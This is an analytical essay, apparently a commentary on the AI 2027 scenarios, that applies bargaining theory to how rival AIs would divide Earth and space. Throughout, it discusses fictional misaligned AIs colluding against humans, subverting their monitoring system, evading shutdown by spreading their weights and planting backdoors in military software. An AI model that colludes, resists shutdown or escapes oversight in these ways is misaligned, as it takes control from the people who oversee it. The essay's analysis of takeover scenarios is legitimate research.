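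If the two sides aren't equally patient, their shares depend on the ratio of their discount rates, the rates at which a delayed share loses value. A side whose rate is twice the other's gets a third. This holds even if both are extremely patient, with rates of, say, 0.02% and 0.01% a year. Neither AI in AI 2027 is in a hurry about space. Agent-5 puts reliability far ahead of speed, and DeepCent-2 wants to spend the rest of time accumulating things. But Safer-4 works for people who have deadlines. For example, in the slowdown ending, the American Vice President trails badly in the presidential race in March 2028 and leads by five points in September, partly thanks to the treaty. To the extent that Safer-4 takes on its overseers' impatience, it bargains from a worse position than an AI that isn't under electoral pressure.

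The model's result depends on how delay hurts each side. If each month without a deal costs each side a fixed amount, such as the expense of an arms race, instead of a percentage of its eventual share, the side with the lower cost gets everything or nearly everything. The model also gives a definite split only if the prize is finely divisible. If the sides can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay costs less than 1%, any split can be an equilibrium. AIs that exchange offers in milliseconds would lose almost nothing by waiting a round, so they would need to divide space into very small portions, which they presumably can.

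### War as an option

The alternating-offers model does not yet include strength, so two equally patient sides split the prize evenly even if one would almost certainly win a war. We can add war back by letting either side attack, instead of continuing to bargain, after it refuses an offer. War is then an outside option, an alternative that happens only if a side chooses it.

Binmore and colleagues reported in 1988 that an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than what its holder would get by bargaining anyway. In that case, the holder gets exactly the value of the option and the other side gets the rest. This is the outside option principle. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) calls the usual practice of putting outside options into Nash's formula as the disagreement point naive, and reports a laboratory test in support.

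In the standard example, ordinary bargaining gives each side 0.5. War is worth 0.667 to the stronger side, so its threat to attack is believable and it gets 0.667. The weaker side gets the remaining 0.333, ten percentage points more than under Nash's formula with war as the disagreement point. Its own war value of 0.133 doesn't affect the split, because it would never choose war over what it is getting. The threat of attack works only until the stronger side is offered as much as it would get from fighting. Beyond that, attacking would leave the stronger side worse off, and the weaker side knows this, so the whole surplus from avoiding war goes to the weaker side.

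The next table compares the two models for different amounts of damage, with p at 5/6 and equal patience.

| Share that war destroys | Stronger side's share if war is the disagreement point | Stronger side's share if war is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 20% | 0.767 | 0.667 |
| 40% | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The gap is widest when war destroys 40% of the prize. If war destroys that much or more, it is worth no more to the stronger side than an even split, so being stronger gains that side nothing.

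The principle depends on the assumption that a side can leave the talks only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve its terms. In a variant by Avner Shaked, a side can also leave as soon as its own offer is refused, as traders who make quick deals over the telephone can. It can then present an offer as final, and Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes this and others in which it doesn't. An AI with its own drones doesn't have to wait for a counter-offer before it attacks, so his variant may be the better description. If the weaker AI believed that an offer was final, it would accept anything above 0.133, and the stronger could get close to 0.867. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached very different conclusions about outside options, which Binmore and colleagues found worrying.

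### Is war a choice or an accident?

In another version of the offers model, impatience plays no part, but each refusal carries a small chance that something outside the two sides' control ends the talks for good. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as that chance gets smaller, with the disagreement point being what each side gets if the talks break down. If each refusal in the standard example carries a 10% risk of accidental war, the stronger side gets 0.772 when it makes the first offer and 0.761 when the weaker side does. Both figures converge on 0.767 as the risk shrinks.

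The stronger AI's share therefore depends on how a war would start. If delay makes an accidental war more likely, Nash's formula with war values applies and the stronger AI gets about 0.77. If war happens only because somebody decides on it, the outside option principle applies and the stronger AI gets about 0.67.

In the slowdown ending, the military build-up continues after the talks of December 2027 and June 2028, and failed talks don't lead straight to war. AI 2027 mostly describes war as a decision, which China considers if it can't get a mutual slowdown, so war looks like an outside option.

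However, the two AIs making the secret deal don't fully control whether their countries go to war. The Chinese leaders could order an attack even if DeepCent-2 advised against it, and the American President has already ignored Safer-3's warning about racing. The two countries are also hacking and sabotaging each other throughout. From the AIs' point of view, a war their governments start is an accident, and it becomes more likely with every month the AIs fail to agree. On this reading, the slowdown ending fits the breakdown model.

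The race ending is harder to classify. To the rest of the world, the arms build-up of 2029 "seems to have a momentum of its own", which suggests that war could start by accident. But the two AIs encouraged the build-up, run most of the weapons, and have already agreed to support each other against the humans, so it would be hard for a war to start unless one of them wanted it. Another possible accident is that humans discover the collusion and shut both AIs down, though that danger has passed by late 2029. In that case both would get nothing, so the disagreement point would be zero for each and Nash's formula would give an even split. The stronger side's option to fight would still guarantee it 0.667 in the standard example.

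Both pressures can operate at once, and the 1989 survey has a formula for that case. The split depends on how the yearly chance of accidental war compares with the rate at which each side discounts the future. Suppose the chance is 5% a year. If both sides discount by 0.1% a year, the stronger side gets 0.761, almost the full Nash figure. If both discount by 5% a year, the formula gives it only 0.633, but it gets 0.667 because it could get that much by fighting. In this example, the risk of accidental war raises the stronger side's share above 0.667 only when the yearly chance is more than about 1.7 times the discount rate.

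This holds even if the AIs negotiate quickly. They might settle everything within a second, when an accidental war is extremely unlikely, but the shares depend on what each would suffer if the talks dragged on. For AIs as patient as Agent-5, even a small risk of accidental war matters more than impatience. This favours the Nash figure in both endings, unless the risk of accident in the race ending is almost zero. Human impatience has the opposite effect. If Safer-4 discounts the future at 5% a year on its overseers' behalf and DeepCent-2 at 0.1%, the formula gives the American side a share of 0.514, and only its option to fight raises that back to 0.667.

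### What caution costs

These figures assume that an AI values a share in proportion to its size. Suppose instead that the stronger side is cautious and that its utility is, as before, the square root of its share. War gives it a 5/6 chance of a 0.8 share, so its expected utility from war is 5/6 × √0.8 = 0.745. It would accept a guaranteed share of 0.556 to avoid the gamble, whereas a side indifferent to risk would insist on 0.667. Maximising the product of the two sides' gains, (√x − 0.745)(0.867 − x), gives the stronger side a share of x = 0.707, six percentage points less than it would get if it were indifferent to risk.

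The stronger AI's share falls further, to 0.646, if the 20% is the chance that the AIs destroy each other and neither gets the prize, because a cautious AI dislikes that risk more than the certain loss of a fifth.

Caution hurts the weaker side as well. The next table uses the square root for whichever side is cautious and keeps the original reading, in which war shrinks the prize to 0.8.

| Which side is cautious | Stronger side's share | Weaker side's share |
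|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.767 | 0.233 |
| Only the stronger | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| Only the weaker | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| Both | 0.800 | 0.200 |

When both sides are equally cautious, the weaker side does worse than when neither is, because it has only a one-in-six chance of winning a war and a cautious side puts a very low value on small chances. If war is an outside option rather than the disagreement point, only the stronger side's caution matters. It would settle for a share of 0.556, which is what war is worth to it, and the weaker side would get 0.444.

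Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that caution doesn't always hurt a bargainer. The usual result, that it does, assumes that the deal itself is safe. If a deal might leave a side worse off than no deal, a more cautious side needs better terms before it will sign, and under Nash's rule it gets them. Their exact conditions for when caution helps cover only cases where the result of disagreement is certain, and the result of a war isn't. But the point applies to DeepCent-2 in the race ending. If it can't fully check the design of Consensus-1, signing the treaty is a gamble, and Agent-5 might have to offer it better terms to make up for the risk.

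Agent-5 refuses to gamble on an early coup, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome would make the same choice, because it loses so little by waiting. AI 2027 shows that Agent-5 is patient, which is an advantage in bargaining, but not that it is very cautious. It gives no evidence about whether Agent-5 would take a fair bet on half the universe.

### Whether "a game-theoretic calculation" has one answer

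Two AIs that agreed on the odds of winning a conflict, the damage it would do, each side's patience and the risk of accident would still have to agree on a rule for dividing space. AI 2027 implies otherwise by comparing the division to a game-theoretic calculation, which two good enough calculators would solve the same way.

The main rival to Nash's rule comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Their rule gives the two sides gains in proportion to the most each could gain from a deal if the other gained nothing. They dropped Nash's condition about irrelevant alternatives because it can produce odd results. Suppose two sides can arrange a gain of 1 for either of them alone or 0.75 for each. Nash's rule picks 0.75 each. Then a new option appears that gives side A a gain of 1 and side B a gain of 0.7. Whatever A gets, B can now get at least as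 much as before and usually more, yet Nash's rule picks the new option and B drops to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both sides 0.77.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give the same split in the standard example. Each side could gain at most 0.2, so the gains are equal and the stronger side gets 0.767. When only the stronger side is cautious, the two splits still match to three decimal places, with the stronger side getting 0.707. The rules give different splits when something limits one side's possible gains. Suppose the Americans would refuse to ratify any treaty that gave the Chinese AI more than a quarter of space. The limit doesn't change the Nash split, because the weaker side was only going to get 0.233. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the limit lowers the weaker side's maximum gain, and the split moves to 0.793 and 0.207. An AI that expected to bargain under this rule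 would have a reason to get its government to announce red lines.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) compare these rules with two more in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. An egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible, and a utilitarian rule maximises the total. In the example with a cautious stronger side, the egalitarian rule gives that side 0.747. The utilitarian rule gives it 0.25 because it needs the resources less, and it would go to war rather than accept that. Both rules require a common unit for the two AIs' utilities, and there is no obvious one for comparing DeepCent-2's satisfaction from research tasks with Safer-4's from American colonies. This is a good reason to expect the AIs to use one of the first two rules.

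Stastny and colleagues also tested separately trained agents that follow different rules. In one game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They must cooperate to collect some of the coins, which benefits one agent more, and the other can make up for this by sometimes taking a coin for itself. Some agents learned to maximise the total and others to penalise inequality. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under one of the rules, pairs that shared a rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.92 with the rules assigned one way and 0.12 with them swapped. In the bad cases, an agent could mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating and punish it.

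They then trained flexible agents, which knew both rules and could switch when they noticed their partner using the other one. Every pair that included a flexible agent scored at least 0.69. But when a flexible agent meets one that sticks to a single rule, it ends up playing by that rule. The researchers argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, because the more partners an agent can cooperate with, the easier it is to exploit.

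For the AIs in AI 2027, the most dangerous disagreement would be about the role of war. Safer-4 could argue that war is the disagreement point and demand a share of 0.767, while DeepCent-2 could argue that war is an outside option and demand 0.333. Both arguments have good theory behind them, but the demands add up to 1.10, which is more than there is to divide. They could meet halfway, with Safer-4 getting 0.717, but expecting this would give each an incentive to start with a more extreme theory. The agents in the experiments were small neural networks that couldn't discuss the problem, so they are weak evidence about two superintelligences that can. The paper suggests training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 would see the clash coming, and they would probably find a compromise, since any split between their two positions is better than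 war for both. The split would depend partly on which of them was more willing to look stubborn, which is close to the traditional negotiation that AI 2027 contrasts with its calculation.

In AI 2027, Safer-4 gets most of space *because* its side is more powerful, so the AIs can't be using the utilitarian rule, which ignores what each side could win by fighting. If they treat war as an outside option and are equally patient, war also can't be as destructive as in the lower rows of the table, where the stronger side gets exactly half. For a side with a 5/6 chance of winning to get more than half, war would have to destroy less than 40% of the prize.

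## From capability to bargaining power

The formulas for the two AIs' shares have no term for capability. The stronger side's share depends on its odds of winning a war, how much of the prize a war would destroy, and each side's patience and caution. An AI that does research twice as fast gets no larger share until the research produces something that would help it win a war or limit the damage. In the standard example, with odds of 5/6 and a war that destroys 20% of the prize, the stronger side's Nash share is 0.767. Interceptors that halved the damage to 10% would raise that share to 0.80, and so would weapons that raised the odds to 7/8.

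AI 2027 gives figures for compute and research speed but not for the odds of victory, so the odds have to be estimated from those figures.

### Turning a lead into odds

Economists use a contest function for this. The most common one is

stronger side's odds of winning = A^m / (A^m + C^m)

where A and C are the strengths of the American and Chinese sides and m measures how decisive an advantage is. Gordon Tullock used this form to study rivals who spend money to win a favour from government. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers battles, elections, lawsuits and quarrels between siblings.

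If m is 1, a side five times as strong as its rival is five times as likely to win. If m is 2, it is 25 times as likely, and if m is 0.5, only about 2.2 times. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, which is the outcome in Lanchester's classic equations of combat.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times China's compute. Its odds of winning are then 0.691 if m is 0.5, 0.833 (the 5/6 of the standard example) if m is 1, and 0.962 if m is 2. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, its Nash shares are about 0.65, 0.77 and 0.87. These values of m are assumptions, and AI 2027 gives no basis for choosing among them.

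How strength is measured matters just as much. In February 2028 the American AI speeds up research 200-fold and the Chinese one 150-fold. With m at 1, this gives the American AI only a 0.571 chance of winning a war and a Nash share of 0.56. The table applies the same steps to four comparisons from the slowdown ending, with war again destroying 20%.

| What counts as strength | Ratio | American share, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
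|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research multipliers, 200 to 150 | 1.3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| The same, if cyberattacks cut China's to 90 | 2.2 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| OpenBrain's compute against China's | 5 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| All American compute against China's | 7 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Every figure in the table, from a bare majority to nearly nine tenths, counts as "most of the resources in space". If war is an outside option, the American side does even worse in the first row. With m at 1, war would be worth 0.457 to it, less than the half it could get by ordinary bargaining, so its lead would gain it nothing. The research lead would be worth as much as the compute lead is at m = 1 only if m were about 5.6.

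Multiplying the two advantages together would count the extra compute twice, because the research multiplier already reflects it. Each is also a poor guide to where the two AIs would stand in July 2028. The multiplier measures speed, so the gap in progress grows over time. Five months at multipliers of 200 and 150 would give America about 83 years of progress at the human pace and China about 63. But Kokotajlo and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has limits. In their illustration, if human researchers would reach those limits in five to ten years, AIs working 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days. At 200 and 150 times human speed, the two AIs would reach them within about a week of each other. After that the multipliers would hardly matter, and the side with more chips and factories would have the advantage.

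Factory capacity is harder to measure. In the slowdown ending, the AIs design new robots at superhuman speed, but factories still have to build them. As late as May 2028, the robot army is much smaller than human armies, though better equipped. Kokotajlo and colleagues start their estimate of American robot production from the country's output of about a million cars a month. They give no matching figure for China, so readers can't use AI 2027 to compare the two countries' capacity to turn designs into weapons.

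Hirshleifer allows p to mean either the chance of winning everything or the fraction of the prize that each side gets. On the second reading, an AI with five times the strength of its rival gets five sixths of space, and no bargaining is needed to work out the division. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* takes nearly this approach. In its example, open competition has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. Gatlen proposes that the AIs instead agree to a lottery that deletes DeepCent-2 with 80% probability and Agent-5 with 20%. This keeps their relative odds at four to one and removes the risk that both are destroyed.

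With the same 0.8 chance of winning and expected damage of 0.5, Nash's rule would instead give a split of 0.65 to 0.35. Nash shares what peace saves equally, while Gatlen shares it in proportion to strength. Under Gatlen's rule, a more destructive war therefore doesn't help the weaker side, and DeepCent-2's weapons lose much of their value.

### Ratios and differences

The contest function above depends only on the ratio of the two sides' strength, so fifty datacentres against ten give the same odds as 5,000 against 1,000. Hirshleifer had two objections to this form. First, it implies that a side which commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. In practice a country may surrender and keep something, because the victor finds it hard to locate and extract all the spoils. Second, extra forces should matter most when the two sides are nearly equal, since going from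 slightly smaller to slightly larger is an enormous gain in battle. In the ratio form the steepest gains come before that point, at about 58% of the rival's strength when m is 2.

His alternative makes the odds depend on the difference between the two sides:

stronger side's odds of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − C)))

where k does the job of m. He thought the ratio form suited something close to an ideal battle, with open ground, full information and weapons that never flag. The difference form suits wars where the loser has places to hide and the winner gets tired, distracted or confused.

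Under the difference form, suppose k is such that 50 units of strength against 10 give a 5/6 chance of winning. If both sides double their forces, the ratio is still five to one, but the difference grows from 40 to 80. The stronger side's chance of winning rises to 25/26, and its Nash share rises from 0.77 to 0.87. Under the ratio form, neither would change. In the race ending, both countries spend 2028 building weapons as fast as they can. If the difference form is right, this build-up helps Agent-5 even if DeepCent-2 matches its growth rate. With the same k, a side with no forces would still have a 12% chance against 50 units, so DeepCent-2's ten units would raise its chance by less than five percentage points.

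Ewerhart notes that the ratio form is the most popular, although accounts of military practice fit the difference form better. Theorists have justified the ratio form in four separate ways, according to a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya. Hwang (2009) found no consensus on which form is more plausible, and warned that switching between them can change a model's results drastically. So two AIs that agreed on every fact about their arsenals could still disagree about the odds if they used different forms.

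### The paradox of power

Both forms treat strength as fixed, but each side also chooses what share of its resources to put into fighting. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to commit a larger share. The richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough.

*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) restates a model in which each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. What the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and a contest function determines each side's share from their fighting efforts. The rich side produces most of the pool, so it shrinks the pool when it moves resources into fighting, while the poor side contributes little and so loses little by fighting for a larger share.

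In the simplest version, the two outputs add up and m is 1. If one side has three times the resources of the other, the weaker side spends everything on fighting, the stronger side spends a third, and they end up with equal incomes. If the ratio is five to one, the weaker side again spends everything and the stronger spends 29%, which splits income 59 to 41. At the same ratio, the split is 74 to 26 when m is 2, and the stronger side's share of income exceeds its 83% share of the resources only when m is above about 3.

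Some of this fits the Chinese side in AI 2027, where DeepCent already uses nearly all of China's AI compute while some of America's is still in use elsewhere. If both sides' fighting efforts matched the model's prediction for a five-to-one gap, the stronger side's Nash share in a deal would be 0.57 instead of 0.77.

But the model depends on the two sides fighting over what they currently produce. If they are fighting over space, a year of lost output is trivial compared with what they could win, so the richer side has no reason to hold back. Both would put everything they could into the fight, and the ratio would return to five to one. Agent-5 cares about long-run control, so the paradox gives DeepCent-2 little help in the race ending. It may help more in the slowdown ending, because Safer-4's overseers have to run an economy and want to win an election, and moving most of their compute and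 factories into weapons would sacrifice much of their present prosperity.

The other condition is that conflict isn't very decisive, but a war between two superintelligences may well be decisive. If one side can track every enemy submarine, or break into the computers that guide the enemy's missiles, the other side can't offset that by spending more on the weapons it already has.

### What a count of chips leaves out

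DeepCent-2 has several kinds of power besides its compute. The most important is its influence over the Chinese state. By June 2028 in the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 advises the government, works inside the military and may be in charge of security at the country's datacentres. Gatlen suggests that it could easily get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb datacentres. He estimates a 70% chance, which he describes as intuition, that it has enough influence to make a deal worthwhile for Agent-5.

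DeepCent-2's bargaining power depends on China's leaders, who would fight for China but not to get DeepCent-2 a larger share of the galaxy. It therefore needs a pretext that they believe, and the arms race provides one in both endings. This limit matters less if the American AI also depends on its government, which differs between the endings. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 reports honestly to the White House and needs its approval. In the race ending, Agent-5 needs approval only nominally, because by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

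The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to AI 2027, lists this freedom to act alone as one of the main advantages of misaligned AIs. They can break laws, lie and exploit any field in which attacking is easier than defending. Aligned AIs have human support and the truth on their side. By this reasoning, DeepCent-2 has an edge over Safer-4 that no measure of compute would include, but not over Agent-5, which is just as unscrupulous and probably better at using these tactics.

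Nuclear weapons give bargaining power mainly through the damage they would do, and America's advantage in chips doesn't shrink China's arsenal. But DeepCent-2 would need somebody to launch the weapons. In the follow-up scenario, neither of the misaligned AIs manages to break into any country's nuclear command systems, so their nuclear threats have to go through human leaders. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether DeepCent-2 could break into these systems.

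A nuclear exchange would be dangerous for DeepCent-2 because its operations are concentrated in one zone beside a power station. This helps with security but creates a single point of failure, whereas American copies could survive in more places. DeepCent-2 would therefore lose heavily by carrying out a nuclear threat. The threat is effective mostly because Beijing might act on it for its own reasons.

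Hidden datacentres would reduce this weakness. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect each country to suspect the other of having some, but they think such sites are worth little. A secret cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. If China kept 5% of its compute hidden and lost the rest, its odds against OpenBrain would be about 1%, with m at 1. The hidden compute might still let a copy of DeepCent-2 survive defeat, and the enemy's victory would be incomplete while it had to keep searching for survivors. Hirshleifer had this kind of refuge in mind for the difference form.

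Undeclared compute becomes more valuable when declared compute is shut down. In the follow-up scenario, a treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for some months, and intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared compute below 5%. If it reached 5%, the undeclared chips would have half as much compute as the chips still running legally, and only the legal chips would have their high-speed connections cut.

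A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's scenario raised a problem that applies to all these sources of power. To gain bargaining power from secret weapons, an AI has to show that it has them, which makes them easier to destroy. DeepCent-2's influence in Beijing and China's missiles are at least partly visible to Safer-4, but a hidden datacentre, though it would help in a war, adds little in the talks unless the other side already assumes it exists.

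### The threat to expose Agent-5

In the race ending, DeepCent-2 also has knowledge it could use as leverage. In early 2028, only DeepCent-2 really understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it could try to tell the humans. Gatlen mentions a version of this threat in which DeepCent-2 convinces the world to shut down both models.

The value to DeepCent-2 of being able to warn the humans depends on how likely they are to believe the warning and act on it successfully. Suppose, in the standard example, that a warning has a 5% chance of getting Agent-5 shut down and leaving DeepCent-2 with everything, and that the two AIs fight with the usual odds if it fails. DeepCent-2's expected value without a deal rises from 0.133 to 0.177, Agent-5's falls from 0.667 to 0.633, and DeepCent-2's Nash share rises from 0.233 to 0.272. Each additional percentage point in the warning's chance of success raises that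 share by about three quarters of a percentage point. A 30% chance would bring it to 0.46, nearly double what it would be without the warning.

If a successful warning instead gets both AIs shut down, each percentage point is worth only about a quarter of a point. Shutting down both is the more likely result, because anyone who took the warning seriously would soon wonder about the AI that gave it. DeepCent-2 would then gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it would do it only if it expected to get nothing anyway.

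AI 2027 implies that a warning from DeepCent-2 would have had almost no chance of success by then, because DeepCent-2 reaches its understanding with Agent-5 just after the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's compute and has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it. The public has also stopped listening to warnings, since earlier predictions of disaster haven't come true. A warning from a Chinese AI during an arms race would be especially easy to dismiss.

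The June 2028 summit in the slowdown ending is a close parallel. The Americans correctly warn about DeepCent-2, but the warning achieves nothing. By then, DeepCent-2 is roughly as well established in Beijing as Agent-5 is in Washington in the race ending.

The threat to warn humans might still give DeepCent-2 some leverage in early 2028. Agent-5 judged a coup too risky only a few months earlier, and it still needs permission for major decisions in mid-2028. DeepCent-2 also has a more receptive audience in Beijing than in Washington. China's leader was already frightened by his own researchers' case for misalignment in November 2027, and he could respond with force even if the Americans did nothing. But in that case the threat is mostly one of war, which the estimates of the odds and the damage already include. The warning adds perhaps a percentage point or two to DeepCent-2's share if humans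 have a few percent chance of acting on it, and much less if AI 2027 is right about when humans lost control.

### A scenario in which the weaker AIs get three quarters

Unlike AI 2027, the follow-up scenario gives exact shares, so one can test them against the model. The two main changes from AI 2027 are that OpenBrain has strong American competitors and that Agent-4 fights back when humans discover it is misaligned.

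Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, then allies with DeepCent's AI, which becomes Deep-2. In late October 2027, the American President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. DeepCent also freezes its copies, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and cloud providers around the world. In November it posts them publicly and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. More than a dozen governments accept, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. Many of them, desperate for help as tensions rise, put it in charge of drones and missiles, and it secretly plants backdoors in the military software of others. It also works with terrorist groups on biological weapons.

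Agent-4 and Deep-2 face Elara-3, an aligned AI from Elaris Labs with most of America's compute behind it. They estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they expect to fall behind quickly. In December, after an Iranian drone strike on an Elaris datacentre, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth, and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe, with 50% going to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies.

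The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the misaligned AIs ask for more than is "fair", given that they would probably lose an all-out conflict. It says Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the death and destruction of a conflict and because, like the humans it represents, it would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to risk annihilation for a small chance of controlling whole galaxies, because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing.

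Both reasons move the split in the right direction, but they would have to be very strong to explain it. If the 10% is the weaker side's odds of winning, war destroys 20% of the prize, and everyone values space in proportion to its amount, the two misaligned AIs together should get between 8% and 28%. Nash's rule gives them 18%, but they get 75%. A more destructive war can't explain this alone, because damage moves the Nash split towards half but never past it. Elara-3 would prefer 25% to fighting only if war destroyed at least 72% of the prize. Bluffing couldn't easily explain it either. Even if Elara-3 believed that the odds were even, war would be worth 40% to it, more than the 25% it gets.

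A strong enough aversion to death and destruction could close the gap. For Nash's rule to give Elara-3 25%, the harm of a war, apart from any loss of territory, would have to count for slightly more than the value of all of space. Some people would accept that, since a war could kill billions, but it is a strong assumption to make about an AI that is also supposed to want space for its country.

Extreme caution could also make 25% the Nash split. Valuing a share by its square root isn't enough, because if the 20% is a chance that nobody gets anything, a side that did so would still hold out for 52%. Elara-3 would have to value a share by raising it to a power of about 0.075, which means it would take a guaranteed ten-thousandth of space over a coin flip for all of it. This sounds absurd for a company dividing profits, but less so for people deciding whether to gamble with everyone's lives,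 since a ten-thousandth of space would still be far more than humanity has ever used.

But the same people appear in AI 2027. Safer-4 also represents American leaders, and the Chinese side also threatens a nuclear war. If Safer-4 were this cautious, it would get only about 20% of space at odds of 5/6, but in the slowdown ending it gets most of space. The two scenarios can't both be right about what a stronger, aligned AI concedes, unless the danger is much greater in one than in the other. That is plausible, since Agent-4 has biological weapons and copies in many countries. But AI 2027 also has a drone race, and its President chooses to race even after being warned about nuclear war. In a comment published with the AI Futures Project's scenario, Kokotajlo suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have started.

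The division between the two misaligned AIs follows power more closely. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of the countries hosting Agent-4. This looks like a split in proportion to strength. Nash's rule would give a two-to-one split only if, without their alliance, Deep-2 could get a share of space 25 percentage points larger than Agent-4's. War can't account for a difference that large, since the two together have a 10% chance of winning. The difference would have to come from the separate deals each could make with Elara-3, which the scenario doesn't describe.

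In AI 2027, Agent-4 gets as much of space as the United States does, although neither superpower runs it any longer. Much of its power comes from having copies in so many places that nobody can destroy them all. DeepCent-2, whose operations are in a single zone, could have spread the same way by publishing its weights, but that would have given Safer-4 the access it needs to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. Agent-4 loses little by publishing because its own government has already declared it misaligned. DeepCent-2 depends on a government that still trusts it, and would risk losing an army if it published.

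## What is divided, and why different goals change the split

The shares worked out so far have been shares of a single good. In the slowdown ending, the AIs divide both Earth and space, and they value Earth very differently. Safer-4's overseers live there, while DeepCent-2 sees the people there as an annoyance. When two parties value things differently, both can benefit if each trades away what it cares about less, which economists call gains from trade. With such trades, a side's share of any one good no longer has to match its power.

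### Trading Earth for space

Suppose Safer-4's side puts half its value on Earth and half on space, while DeepCent-2 puts 2% on Earth and 98% on space. These weights are assumptions, like the odds of 5/6 in the standard example. The winner of a war would take both Earth and space, minus the fifth that war destroys, so war is still worth 0.667 to the stronger side and 0.133 to the weaker.

If the two sides ignored their different preferences, they could apply the earlier 0.767 to 0.233 split to Earth and space separately. DeepCent-2 would then hold 23.3% of Earth, which it values as much as 0.5% of space, while Safer-4's side values it as much as 23.3% of space. Trading it for any additional share of space between those two figures would leave both better off, so DeepCent-2 should trade away its whole share of Earth.

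The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war, determines how they divide space. Safer-4's side gets a value of 0.5 from having all of Earth, so it needs only a third of space to match what it expects from fighting. DeepCent-2 needs 13.6% of space to match its own war value. DeepCent-2's share of space can therefore be anything from 13.6% to 66.7%, and the product of the gains is largest halfway between, at 40.1%. Safer-4 gets all of Earth and the other 59.9% of space.

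The deal is worth 0.799 to the American side and 0.393 to DeepCent-2, compared with 0.767 and 0.233 if each good were split separately. DeepCent-2 has a one-in-six chance of winning a war but ends up with two fifths of space, about 27 percentage points more than the 13.3% it could expect from fighting. It gets 10 of those points from its half of what peace saves and the other 17 in exchange for Earth.

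The result is more lopsided if war is an outside option, meaning it happens only if a side chooses it. The American side then gets exactly its war value, Earth plus one third of space, and the weaker AI gets twice as much space as the stronger one.

### Whose ambitions Safer-4 bargains for

The next table varies the weight that the American side puts on Earth and keeps everything else the same.

| Weight the American side puts on Earth | Its share of space if war is the disagreement point | Its share of space if war is an outside option |
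|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76% | 66% |
| 25% | 71% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 61% | 50% | 15% |
| 75% | 27% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

Under the Nash solution, the American side gets less than half of space once it puts more than about 61% of its value on Earth, and none once it passes 82%. If war is an outside option, these thresholds fall to one third and two thirds. Even with none of space, the American side can get most of what it values. If it puts 90% of its value on Earth, it gets 90% of what it cares about, and DeepCent-2 gets 98%.

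In AI 2027, however, Safer-4 gets "most of the resources in space". On these assumptions, it must be bargaining for a side that cares a lot about space, but its overseers don't seem to in July 2028, when they are worried about an election, public anger over jobs, and China. Safer-4 tells DeepCent-2 that its American masters are "as yet not ambitious enough to realize their destiny". It expects to help them fill the universe with colonies one day, so it seems to be bargaining for what they will want later.

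The American share could have other explanations. People who care only about Earth might still want most of space, to keep a hostile neighbour from growing much larger than they are. Or the American side may be more powerful than the standard example assumes. With odds of 99%, the Nash solution would give it more than half of space if it put less than about 79% of its value on Earth.

Assuming that each part of space is as valuable as the last favours the Americans, because people probably care more about their first galaxy than their thousandth. If the American side still puts half its weight on space but values its share by the square root of its size, that share falls from 60% to 48%, which is no longer "most". For an AI that wants to accumulate compute forever, additional space does not lose value in this way.

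Both sides also have a reason to misstate what they want. If Safer-4 could convince DeepCent-2 that Americans put only 2% of their value on Earth, it would get Earth and 76% of space, which the Americans would value at 0.881 instead of 0.799. Safer-4 talks of filling the universe, as an honest AI with ambitious overseers would, but a bluffing AI would say the same. DeepCent-2 instead opens by admitting that it would sell out the Chinese population for little in return. If it had successfully pretended to value Earth as much as the Americans do, it could have gotten up to 47% of space instead of 40%.

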